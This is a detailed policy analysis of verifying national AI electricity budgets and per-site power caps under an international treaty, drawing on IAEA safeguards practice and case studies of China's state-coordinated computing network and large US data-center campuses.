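Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that utilities cannot see how much of a site's electricity goes to computers and how much to cooling. They also cannot see how much goes to AI. The group wants the American government to make operators report computing equipment, cooling, backup systems and power sources separately. These reports would help, but a treaty would still have to define AI use.

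Suppose one of the 60-megawatt sites holds a mixture of machines. Its AI racks draw 30 megawatts, its other computers draw 14.4, and cooling and electrical losses take the remaining 15.6. An honest operator could report three different figures:

| What counts as AI | One site | 500 such sites |
|---|---|---|
| AI racks only | 30 megawatts | 15 gigawatts |
| AI racks and their share of cooling and losses | 40.5 megawatts | 20 gigawatts |
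| The whole building, because most of its computing is AI | 60 megawatts | 30 gigawatts |

Two countries that used different rules could each accuse the other of cheating by 10 gigawatts, with every meter in both countries working perfectly.

The worldwide AI share is uncertain for similar reasons. The IEA puts all data centers at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. For AI-focused data centers, its summary gives growth rates but no total. The growth rates do allow a rough estimate. All data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. In 2025 the AI-focused ones grew by 50%. If A is what they used in 2024 and g is the growth rate of all the others, then:

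1.5 × A + (1 + g) × (415 − A) = 485

The answer depends heavily on g:

| Growth of other data centers in 2025 | AI-focused data centers in 2025 | Share of total | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 210 terawatt-hours | 43% | 24 gigawatts |
| 5% | 164 terawatt-hours | 34% | 19 gigawatts |
| 10% | 107 terawatt-hours | 22% | 12 gigawatts |

The IEA's forecast is roughly consistent with all three rows, so it can't be used to tell which is right. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030. If other data centers kept growing at their 2025 rate, each row would lead to a total between 900 and 930 terawatt-hours, close to the IEA's projection of 950. Chip counts are also inconclusive. At one kilowatt each, Epoch AI's 20.2 million chips would draw about 20 gigawatts, but older chips need less than that, the newest need more than twice as much, and not all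 of them run at full power. The "AI-focused" label also applies to whole buildings, so it leaves out the AI that runs in ordinary data centers.

Inspectors inside a building could do much better than this by metering the AI racks separately. They would need an agreed list of AI chips, like the one in American export controls. Identifying AI work from the pattern of power use alone would be harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government with money and expertise could probably defeat this method, although temporary access to the code would improve the method's chances. A site's batteries would also blur the pattern at the grid meter.

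The simplest solution could be to count, by default, all the electricity at any site with more than a certain number of AI chips, unless the operator puts the other computers behind a separate meter that inspectors can examine. Operators who wanted a lower figure would have to provide the evidence for it. For example, a bank with a few AI racks in a large data center would have to install an extra meter or use up some of its country's AI budget on ordinary banking.

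### Shared halls

If budgets follow ownership or each company has a quota, the government has to divide a shared data center's electricity among its tenants. Leases and meters on each tenant's racks would show how much power that tenant uses. Cloud companies can assign machines to different customers from hour to hour, so billing records may be the only evidence of each customer's use.

A country's count can easily miss the power used for cooling in shared halls. If the tenants of a 60-megawatt hall report only what their racks draw, and the landlord reports nothing because it runs no AI, 15.6 megawatts go uncounted. Across 500 such halls, that would be 7.8 gigawatts. It is just as easy to count 44.4 megawatts twice, if the landlord reports the whole hall and the tenants also report their racks. A treaty could prevent both errors by making whoever holds the grid connection responsible for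 the site's total. Tenants would report only their shares of that total, and the shares would have to add up to it.

### Which errors matter

Meter errors largely cancel out when there are many sites. Suppose each meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 2%, which is 1.2 megawatts at a 60-megawatt site. Some meters read high and others low. For independent errors, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of sites:

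1.2 megawatts × √500 ≈ 27 megawatts

That is less than 0.1% of 30 gigawatts. The errors don't cancel if they have a common cause. If every meter came from the same factory and read 2% low, the total would be 600 megawatts too low, however many sites the country had. Inspectors can find a shared error by testing a few meters against a trusted instrument.

Errors in the AI share do not cancel out either, because they usually come from a rule that applies everywhere. If a country declares that 70% of the 30 gigawatts goes to AI and the real figure is 75%, it has left out 1.5 gigawatts. The table shows the training run that the missing power from each error could support, using Epoch AI's racks at 30% utilization.

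| Error | Power | Computation in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 2% meter errors | 27 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| One missing site | 60 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| All meters 2% low | 600 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 25 missing sites | 1.5 gigawatts | 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| AI share wrong by five percentage points | 1.5 gigawatts | 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The largest of these runs would use 15 times as much computation as Grok 4. Missing one site would affect the total more than the combined random error of 500 electricity meters. Negotiators should therefore accept ordinary commercial meters and focus on finding all the sites and agreeing on what counts as AI.

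### What nuclear inspectors do about the same problem

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked accounts of this kind for decades to make sure that countries do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. It starts from a *significant quantity*, which its glossary of inspection terms defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive (IAEA, 2022). This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

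Inspectors then compare what a plant should have with what it does have. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − stock found at the end

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, adds 5,000 and ships 4,900 should have 600 kilograms left. If the operator finds only 570, the MUF is 30 kilograms, almost four significant quantities.

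A gap in the yearly balance might mean nothing, because the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If 5,000 kilograms of plutonium pass through in a year, that is 50 kilograms, or more than six significant quantities. A government could take a few kilograms at a time and blame measurement error, a method the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

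In its guidance for designers of large plutonium plants, the IAEA explains that measurement errors tend to be a fixed percentage, often 1% to 2%, so larger plants have larger errors in kilograms. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years and want a 95% chance of noticing a real theft, the theft has to be about 3.3 times the standard error. With a 1% error, they could reliably notice the loss of 8 kilograms only at a plant that handled less than about 240 kilograms a year. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* recounts.

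An AI agreement would also need a significant quantity. If negotiators chose the computation used for Grok 4, running it over 100 days would draw about 100 megawatts. By the same 3.3-times rule, the standard error in the 30-gigawatt total could be no more than 30 megawatts, or 0.1%. Random meter errors come to 27 megawatts, just within that limit. The estimate of the AI share would be far too imprecise, because its standard error could be no more than a tenth of a percentage point. With a standard error of five points, inspectors could reliably detect cheating only if it reached about five gigawatts, a sixth of the country's declared total.

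The IAEA has responded at large plants by adding other kinds of checks instead of relying on ever more measurements. Inspectors watch the process with cameras and sensors, put seals on equipment, and arrive unannounced or at short notice. A second lesson is that accurate records are not enough. In the early 1990s, the IAEA discovered nuclear material at undeclared locations in countries whose declared plants it was already inspecting. It then sought wider powers to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that provides them.

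Electricity is harder to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can't measure it again later. If they doubt the records, they can reweigh plutonium, but for last month's electricity they depend on the meter having worked at the time. Chips are much easier to account for than either, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. The IAEA expects no measurement error for material that comes in sealed, countable items such as fuel rods, so their MUF should be zero, and any other figure means that something has gone wrong. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, partly because few companies make advanced chips and partly because training can be split across many small sites.

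A power budget would work best alongside a chip register. A site with 20,000 registered H100s should draw about 20 megawatts at full load. If it draws 35 megawatts, inspectors have a reason to visit and check for unregistered chips.

The checks also have to be frequent. The IAEA bases its inspection schedule partly on how quickly a country could turn each material into bomb parts, which ranges from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. A country with 1.5 gigawatts of uncounted power could repeat the computation used for Grok 4 in about a week. Annual totals are adequate for energy statistics, but they would arrive long after the model was finished.

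### Letting a rival check

A rival's inspectors could visit a sample of the 500 sites instead of all of them. Suppose the government hid 1.5 gigawatts of AI use by declaring 25 whole data centers as ordinary computing. If inspectors chose 50 sites at random, they would have a 93% chance of picking at least one of the 25. If the government instead understated AI use by three megawatts at every site, every site they visited would have a false declaration, but they would have to count racks carefully to notice.

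Random visits are much worse at catching a small violation. If only one of the 500 declarations were false, 50 visits would have a 10% chance of finding it. Visits can't find a site that isn't on the list, so for that the other side needs satellites, chip records and informants. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, which need no new technology, but warn that success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people were.

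Governments may refuse to provide the records. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives a reason in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article about an agreement to declare large training runs. He argues that records showing a rival that a country is complying also show the rival what the country can do. Detailed data could show how fast a government can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Outages would show how reliable the system is. A rival could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

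A list of 500 sites with their hourly power use would help a military planner choose targets, and competitors could see from it when a company had started a large training run. Companies object to disclosure even when no rival government is involved. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) has asked the EU to balance transparency in its rating scheme against business confidentiality. The EU publishes only combined figures on its public dashboard, which protects individual companies but would not let a foreign government check any particular site.

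Daley expects a cycle in which a government that fears spying provides less data, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the demand makes the first government more afraid. He proposes that monitoring separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country be able to verify what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state.

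Several existing practices would at least reduce what the records reveal. Both sides could examine a meter, seal it and set it to report only a weekly total. This would hide hourly patterns and short outages, but weekly totals would still be frequent enough to catch most large runs before they ended. Hourly readings could stay on site under seal, and inspectors would open them only if a total looked wrong. The IAEA suggests a similar arrangement for sensitive engineering drawings, which can stay under the agency's seals in an area the operator controls.

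The IAEA also uses "mailbox" declarations, in which a plant's operator regularly files data that it cannot change afterwards. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the data with the plant. In an AI agreement, each country could file its site readings this way and reveal only the national total. Inspectors would open the files of the sites they had picked at random. The other 450 sites' files would stay confidential, but their operators would still have to file honest figures because they could not know in advance which sites would be picked.

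A strict rule on what counts as AI also helps here. If a country agrees to count all of a military data center's electricity as AI, inspectors can read a meter on the power line outside the fence without entering the site, as long as it has no generators of its own. This keeps the site's work secret, but the country uses up some of its budget on electricity that may not have gone to AI.

None of this can hide the national total, because that is what the agreement limits. A country may not want to confirm how far ahead it is or admit that it is behind. Daley thinks a leading country that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

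The number of inspections would be a political choice too. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from seismology. With 20 visits, inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 25 false declarations among 500 sites, and with 50 visits they would have a 93% chance. Negotiators can calculate how much each extra visit improves the chance of detection, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

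## China's state-coordinated computing network under each limit

China already has much of what a national power budget would need. State-owned companies run the grids and meter the data centers, central planners choose the regions where computing should grow, and a government platform monitors about 70% of the country's AI computing. But officials in Beijing can direct far fewer chips than they can monitor, private companies use a large share of the capacity, and local governments compete to build more.

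### Who plans, owns and runs the system

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, leads the work. In June its spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the national computing network, with the commission providing coordination and guidance (China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026)). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets the rules for connecting data centers, and the National Energy Administration oversees their electricity supply. Data and environment officials are also involved. Dagong, a Chinese credit rating agency, thinks coordination among these departments needs to improve.

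*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts. State-owned telecom operators own a third of the national capacity. The private company ByteDance occupies about a fifth and rents nearly all of it, so a quota for each owner would not cover the country's largest tenant. Private and state companies also build together. Quartz (2026) reported in April that Alibaba runs a cluster in Guangdong with China Telecom, one of the state operators.

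Local governments have their own reasons to build data centers. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, describes a nationwide scramble for them in which some major cities are losing investment to towns and counties. *全国500座智算中心*, a Chinese commentary by 赛格大道 (2026), attributes the scramble to how superiors assess local officials, which is by the money invested, the racks installed and the petaflops of computing speed (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Companies, however, care about the price of an hour of chip time. Local government financing companies, many already deep in debt, pay for most of the local centers.

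### The hubs and the national network in 2026

The government launched "East Data, West Computing" in 2022 to move data centers from crowded eastern cities to western provinces with cheap wind, solar and hydroelectric power. The plan now has eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centers and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

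In June 2026 China's AI computing capacity reached 2.185 × 10²¹ operations per second, 177% more than a year earlier. This equals about 2.2 million H100s at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. The number of H100s could be half that, because Xinhua does not give the precision and chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Inner Mongolia had about a sixth of the national capacity in August, based on the regional figure in *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

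More than 70 high-capacity links join the hubs and other important regions. A signal can travel between any two hubs in about 20 milliseconds, according to the news site Huanqiu.

The state directs part of this network and only plans the rest. It chooses the hubs, and its companies build the power lines and much of the fiber. Private companies decide whether to move west, and many do because it is cheap there. An Alibaba manager told Yicai (*Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*) that a data center in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, could save five billion yuan ($740 million) a year on electricity over one of the same size elsewhere.

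Joining the data centers into a single network is mostly still a plan. In its action plan for connecting computing resources (*算力互联互通行动计划*), MIIT aims to link leading companies' public computing by the end of 2026 and to have most of the country's public computing on common standards by 2028. "Public" probably excludes chips that a company keeps for its own use.

A national node is supposed to give each resource in the system a unique identifying code (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知*, 2026). Joining seems to be voluntary, at least in Shanghai, where the city's data bureau has advertised for computing suppliers. Suppliers that join must report the type and amount of computing they have (Shanghai Municipal Data Bureau, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, 2026).

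The 70% figure comes from Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026), which describes a national platform for monitoring and distributing computing power. Connecting to the platform does not put a company's chips under state control. The government's national service platform works as a marketplace, with more than 10,000 business users and over 2,000 computing products. In January, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026) that computing across regions and owners was still hard to find, schedule and use well. Telecom operators, local governments and supercomputing centers had each built their own networks.

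### Idle and poorly used centers

China had more than 500 AI computing centers operating in June 2026, many of them lightly used, and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. 赛格大道 cites an estimate by a research institute at the server maker Inspur that the centers use about 30% of their computing power on average. CAICT's figures for 2025 are similar, with customers using 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion chip-hours that suppliers offered.

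These numbers need care. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) examines a widely repeated claim that up to 80% of China's data centers are idle, and objects that it mixes AI centers with ordinary ones. Guancha also lists five things people mean by utilization:

- the share of racks that hold equipment
- the share of installed machines that are switched on
- how hard the chips work
- how much of a training run's time goes to useful computation
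- how much of the capacity earns money

One center in western China, built for about 1,000 chips, had filled less than half its racks and used less than 30% of what it had installed.

The best clusters are full. Tencent's president said the company wanted more chips in 2025 but could not buy them, according to China Securities Journal (2026). In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) blames the idle capacity on incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Better scheduling might bring some of it into use. In Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026), an executive at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon claims that sharing work among centers raised one network's utilization from under 50% to full load.

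### What CENI can do

The China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), also called the Future Network Test Facility, opened in December 2025 after more than a decade of construction. It has 55,000 kilometers of optical fiber and reaches 40 cities. According to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025), the network's director, Liu Yunjie, said that computing centers joined by it achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single center.

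The headline is misleading because CENI is a research network on which scientists and companies test new network designs. It can host 4,096 experiments at once. In its best-known demonstration, it carried 72 terabytes of telescope data about 1,000 kilometers in 1.6 hours. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* calculates the speed at about 100 gigabits per second and notes that CENI's results come from controlled demonstrations.

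There is little public evidence about AI training on CENI. In Xinhua's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), Liu said that training a model with around 100 billion parameters across regions takes more than 500,000 rounds, each lasting about 16 seconds on CENI. At that rate, the run would last at least 93 days. Neither Xinhua nor Gizmodo names a finished model, the number of chips or the distance between the sites, so outsiders cannot check the 98% figure.

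The 16 seconds may be a clue to how the training worked. A gradient for 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, is 1.6 terabits, which takes exactly 16 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. If this is not a coincidence, the sites would have had to compute and send data at the same time to reach 98%. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would be fast enough for DiLoCo but about 10,000 times too slow for ordinary training on ten 100-megawatt sites.

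### China Telecom's trials

China Telecom has published more about its own experiments. In one, it trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, on 1,024 chips connected over 120 kilometers of fiber in Tianjin. The chips worked at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single site, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. When one optical channel failed, efficiency fell by over 40%, and a fiber break lasting more than 100 milliseconds could stop the run. China Telecom therefore built a backup system that reroutes the signal within 50 milliseconds.

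A later trial used a 177-billion-parameter model and 500 kilometers of fiber between Tianjin and Beijing. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports 97% to 99% of single-site performance. The cities are less than 100 kilometers apart, so China Telecom reached 500 kilometers by sending the signal around a loop. The trial was a fair test of the delay, but it was easier than running data centers in distant provinces.

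The trials were also small. A thousand chips draw about one megawatt, a hundredth of what a site could use under a 100-megawatt limit. The link carried 3.2 terabits per second, and ten sites at that limit would need about 300 times as much to train one large model in the usual way. The trials show that state operators have the skills to join sites together, but not that anyone in China has done it at a scale that would matter for a treaty.

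### How large the sites are

China's largest AI sites are new, and the published figures often describe what the owners plan to build.

| Site | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Envision Galaxy Campus, Ulanqab | 2 gigawatts planned | Opened August 2026 |
| Z.ai data center | 1 gigawatt | Built, partly switched on by August 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 169 megawatts, not counting cooling | Operating, estimate from July 2026 |

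The energy company Envision says its campus can support a million chips, but the announcement in Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) does not say how many Envision has installed. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* attributes the figure for the AI developer Z.ai to one unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg.

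Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates from satellite images that the site has computing power equal to 32,000 H100s. An earlier Epoch AI list gave 66,000, so estimates for even a well-studied site can be uncertain by a factor of two.

Zhangbei also needs more than five kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about one kilowatt at a site full of H100s. A 100-megawatt limit would therefore allow about 19,000 H100-equivalents at a site like Zhangbei and about 100,000 at a site with H100s. Epoch AI thinks Zhangbei uses H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules. Chan (2026) says in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Huawei's large systems are also less power-efficient than comparable American ones. China would have good reason to object to equal limits in megawatts. The United States could reply that the computing power China could run under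 its limit would grow fastest as its chips caught up.

Most Chinese data centers are much smaller. The 1,000 or so that Everlyn and colleagues mapped average about 24 megawatts. At the end of 2025, China had 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips, according to the National Energy Administration. So fewer than one in ten of the 500 AI centers can have that many chips, unless some hold several smaller clusters that add up to 10,000.

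### A site limit in China

The 1,000 data centers total 24 gigawatts, an average of 24 megawatts each. At most 240 of them could reach 100 megawatts, so at least three quarters must be smaller than that, and at least half must be below 50 megawatts. The true shares are probably much higher, since many sites are far below the average. A site limit would mainly restrict the new campuses in places like Ulanqab and would not affect most of the country's existing data centers.

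Ulanqab would also be a hard test for an aggregation rule. The city had about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025, and 赛格大道 puts its built and planned capacity at 12.5 gigawatts in June 2026. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies have signed 109 computing projects in one development zone there. ByteDance could rent neighboring halls from several owners, and the Sanders bill's wording would not count them together. A developer could split a one-gigawatt run among ten halls in the city and would need only short cables to connect them.

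Local officials would have little reason to stop developers from splitting a large data center into smaller ones to stay under the cap, because five 80-megawatt projects earn them the same credit for investment and racks as one 400-megawatt project. Foreign governments would also get less warning of new data centers in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year, while American developers wait in a long queue for grid connections.

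State-built links also make it easier to split training between cities. The 20-millisecond delay between hubs is short enough for training, and Fang Lei of the computing company Jiuzhang told China Securities Journal that the yearly fee to rent a fast connection, which might once have exceeded a million yuan, had fallen to between 200,000 and 300,000. A company developing a large model can now buy computing from Jiuzhang and another supplier and use both sites together. Fang expects customers to build the systems that combine the sites without waiting for the state.

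Incompatible hardware is a bigger obstacle. China's centers use many kinds of chips with different software, which makes it hard to combine an arbitrary set of local centers into one training system. A company with the same chips at several sites avoids this problem. Z.ai already has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

A rule that counted data centers joined by a fast link as one site would conflict with Chinese policy, because the government is building the network so that distant centers can work together. Chinese negotiators would probably reject the rule or ask for an exemption for public infrastructure, and that exemption would remove most of the rule's effect.

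### A national power budget in China

A budget would suit China's institutions better than a cap on each data center. The central government has long set energy targets for the provinces, and large new projects need an energy review before construction. The NDRC could divide an AI budget among the provinces in the same way, and each province could approve projects until it had used up its share.

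China could not enforce an AI electricity budget with its existing quotas. It has been replacing limits on energy use with limits on carbon emissions, and a data center that runs on wind power uses almost none of a carbon quota. The budget would need separate quotas in megawatts. Provinces would also argue about whose quota should cover a shared site. For example, Chongqing is encouraging companies to help build a computing base that would serve it from Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometers away (Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026)).

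Grid companies can already identify data centers' electricity use from their meters. 陈 (2026) reports in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式* that data centers in Shenzhen used 273 gigawatt-hours between May 1 and May 27, an average of about 420 megawatts. Use in one district had risen by 85% in a year. The article also gives the growth in electricity use at 307 data centers across Guangdong province. Officials who can produce such figures within days could keep a running total of data center electricity use for a treaty.

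But a growing share of the electricity may bypass the grid's meters. In May the government allowed several users to share a private line from a wind or solar farm and gave computing centers priority. Envision says more than 80% of its campus's electricity comes through direct connections of this kind. If the campus reached its planned two gigawatts, a meter at the grid connection would show less than 400 megawatts on average, so the treaty would need meters on the private lines too.

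Because of the idle centers, it matters especially whether the budget counts capacity or recorded peaks. If it counted capacity, half-empty halls in poor counties would use up part of the budget that Alibaba or ByteDance wanted. Beijing might welcome a reason to close them, but the local governments that borrowed to build them would not. If it counted recorded peaks, empty halls would use none of the budget, and China would keep them in reserve.

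A budget near China's current use might change little at first, because chips are scarcer than electricity. 赛格大道 estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, compared with demand for at least 4.2 million. Chinese companies make up part of the difference by renting computing abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas capacity these companies lease to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost four gigawatts, not counting chips rented from Western cloud companies. If the treaty counted a data center's electricity only toward the budget of the country where it stands, none of this overseas computing would use up China's budget.

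### Why other countries might not believe the count

The National Energy Administration publishes two very different figures for data center electricity. In May 2026 it reported that all of China's computing centers used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity (廖, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, 2026). Its regular statistics include a category for "internet data services," which used 49.4 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand*, 2026).

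That growth rate implies about 34 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025. If consumption in the second half was between 34 and 49, data centers in the narrower category used 69 to 84 terawatt-hours that year, at most half of the 170. The category probably covers companies whose main business is running data centers and leaves out many data centers that banks, telecom operators and government offices run for themselves. Neither figure separates AI from other computing.

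| Figure | Energy | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| All computing centers, 2025 | 170 terawatt-hours | 19 gigawatts |
| "Internet data services," first half of 2026 | 49.4 terawatt-hours | 11 gigawatts |
| All computing centers, official forecast for 2030 | 800 terawatt-hours | 91 gigawatts |

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection of only 950 terawatt-hours for the whole world. The research firm Wood Mackenzie expects a similar figure for China, 774 terawatt-hours (China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026)). The forecasts for China may include buildings that the IEA leaves out, or they may assume much faster growth. China could use the higher forecast in negotiations to ask for a large budget.

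Published estimates of China's capacity vary even more, by a factor of 15 according to Everlyn and colleagues. Dagong reports 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, or about 34 gigawatts at the usual 2.5 kilowatts each. That is 10 gigawatts more than Everlyn and colleagues found in the data centers they mapped.

An American official would therefore have little independent evidence to check a Chinese declaration against. The grid companies, the telecom operators and the monitoring platform all answer to the government that makes the declaration. The platform could help if foreign inspectors were allowed to compare its records with the meters, but it leaves out about 30% of China's AI computing. Based on the official capacity figure, that share is equal to roughly 650,000 H100s. The chips left out would draw about 0.65 gigawatts if they were as efficient as H100s, and almost 3.5 gigawatts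 if they were as efficient as the chips at Zhangbei.

The central government could also be mistaken about its own total. Local officials now gain by reporting as much computing as possible, but a budget would give them a reason to underreport. A county that hid a 20-megawatt center to save its quota could make the national declaration false without anyone in Beijing knowing.

Wood Mackenzie expects the eight hubs to hold more than 70% of China's computing capacity, so inspectors could cover most of the total with sealed meters at the hubs' substations and on their private power lines. The other 30% is spread over hundreds of smaller sites and would have drawn almost six gigawatts on average in 2025 if its share of the electricity matched its share of capacity.

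## America's private data centers under each limit

American companies choose where to build their data centers, which look dispersed compared with the eight computing hubs chosen by China's planners. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reports a Harvard-led team's estimate that 403 American data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of 9.4 gigawatts, or 23 megawatts per data center, so at most 93 of the 403 can average 100 megawatts or more. American data centers are still unevenly distributed. In Oregon, their share of the state's electricity use rose from about 3% to 23% in a decade.

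AI computing is more concentrated. In September, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and most of the listed sites are in the United States. The table shows the three largest sites in November. Its computing power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceXAI was formerly xAI.

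| Campus | Companies involved | Power for computing equipment | Power for the whole site | Cut needed to meet a 100-megawatt limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts | About 1,240 megawatts | 92% |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 megawatts | About 1,320 megawatts | 92% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI, Oracle, Crusoe | 824 megawatts | About 1,150 megawatts | 91% |

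The whole-site figures use Epoch AI's default allowances for cooling and electrical losses, which are 20% for the big cloud companies and 40% for everyone else. These allowances put Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. An error of that size could change whether a site near the limit is over it, but not whether a site at more than ten times the limit is.

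"Dispersed" therefore describes American data centers in general fairly well, but not the sites that matter most to a treaty. The record for power at a single site has also doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that rate, the largest site would have about four gigawatts of computing equipment by mid-2028. The largest site Epoch AI knows of for that year, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2.3 gigawatts, so growth may be slowing. But companies can build a working data center on empty land in under two years, which leaves time for a larger project to appear.

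### Fairwater and the network between its sites

Microsoft has a second Fairwater campus in Atlanta, about 700 miles from the one in Wisconsin, and says the two operate as a unified system (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*). They share a dedicated fiber network that Microsoft calls the AI WAN (wide area network). Microsoft says it added more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in a year (*Infinite scale*, 2025). Some of the cable is new, and some is older cable that it bought years ago and repurposed (Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). Telecom companies usually count every strand in a cable separately, so the routes are probably much shorter.

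Microsoft's network is meant to split work across data centers, which would undermine a cap on each one. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs describes it as a network of sites supporting one job. The distance between the sites is not much of an obstacle, since Nvidia's 2025 test covered almost as many miles.

Microsoft and Epoch AI disagree about whether large training runs need to be split across data centers yet. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility, and it spread Fairwater over several regions to get enough electricity. In the same month, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that the largest training run in late 2027 would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and that one Fairwater data center would have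 room for twice that. Its best guess was that single-site training would remain normal for two years.

A site limit would settle the disagreement by forbidding the enormous campuses in Epoch AI's forecast. Microsoft has already paid for much of the fiber it would need to respond.

### What a site limit would do

Any of the limits discussed so far, from 10 to 100 megawatts, would immediately cover the three campuses in the table. It would eventually cover almost every American site on Epoch AI's list, because Epoch AI generally lists an American site only if its owner plans about 100 megawatts or more of computing equipment.

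Owners would find it hard to deny a violation this large, because satellite images and permits can confirm each other. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha that has seven cooling towers with two fans each. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the building had a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

If a 100-megawatt limit applied to the whole of each existing site, Amazon could keep about 83 megawatts of computing equipment at New Carlisle, Indiana, and would have to switch off or move the other 954. In Epoch AI's current cost model, a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $26 billion, and the land, buildings and utility works for it cost $12 billion. At those prices, the 954 megawatts of equipment would be worth $25 billion. To keep using it all, Amazon would need a dozen more sites, costing around $11 billion,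 and would leave buildings and electrical works of about the same value unused at New Carlisle.

Amazon would probably ask the government to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts do not treat every expensive regulation as a taking, so the outcome would be uncertain.

Exempting existing campuses would avoid the cost, but China would probably refuse because the exemption would preserve the American lead. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A compromise might let existing sites shrink in stages, for example by forbidding owners to replace chips that fail or become obsolete.

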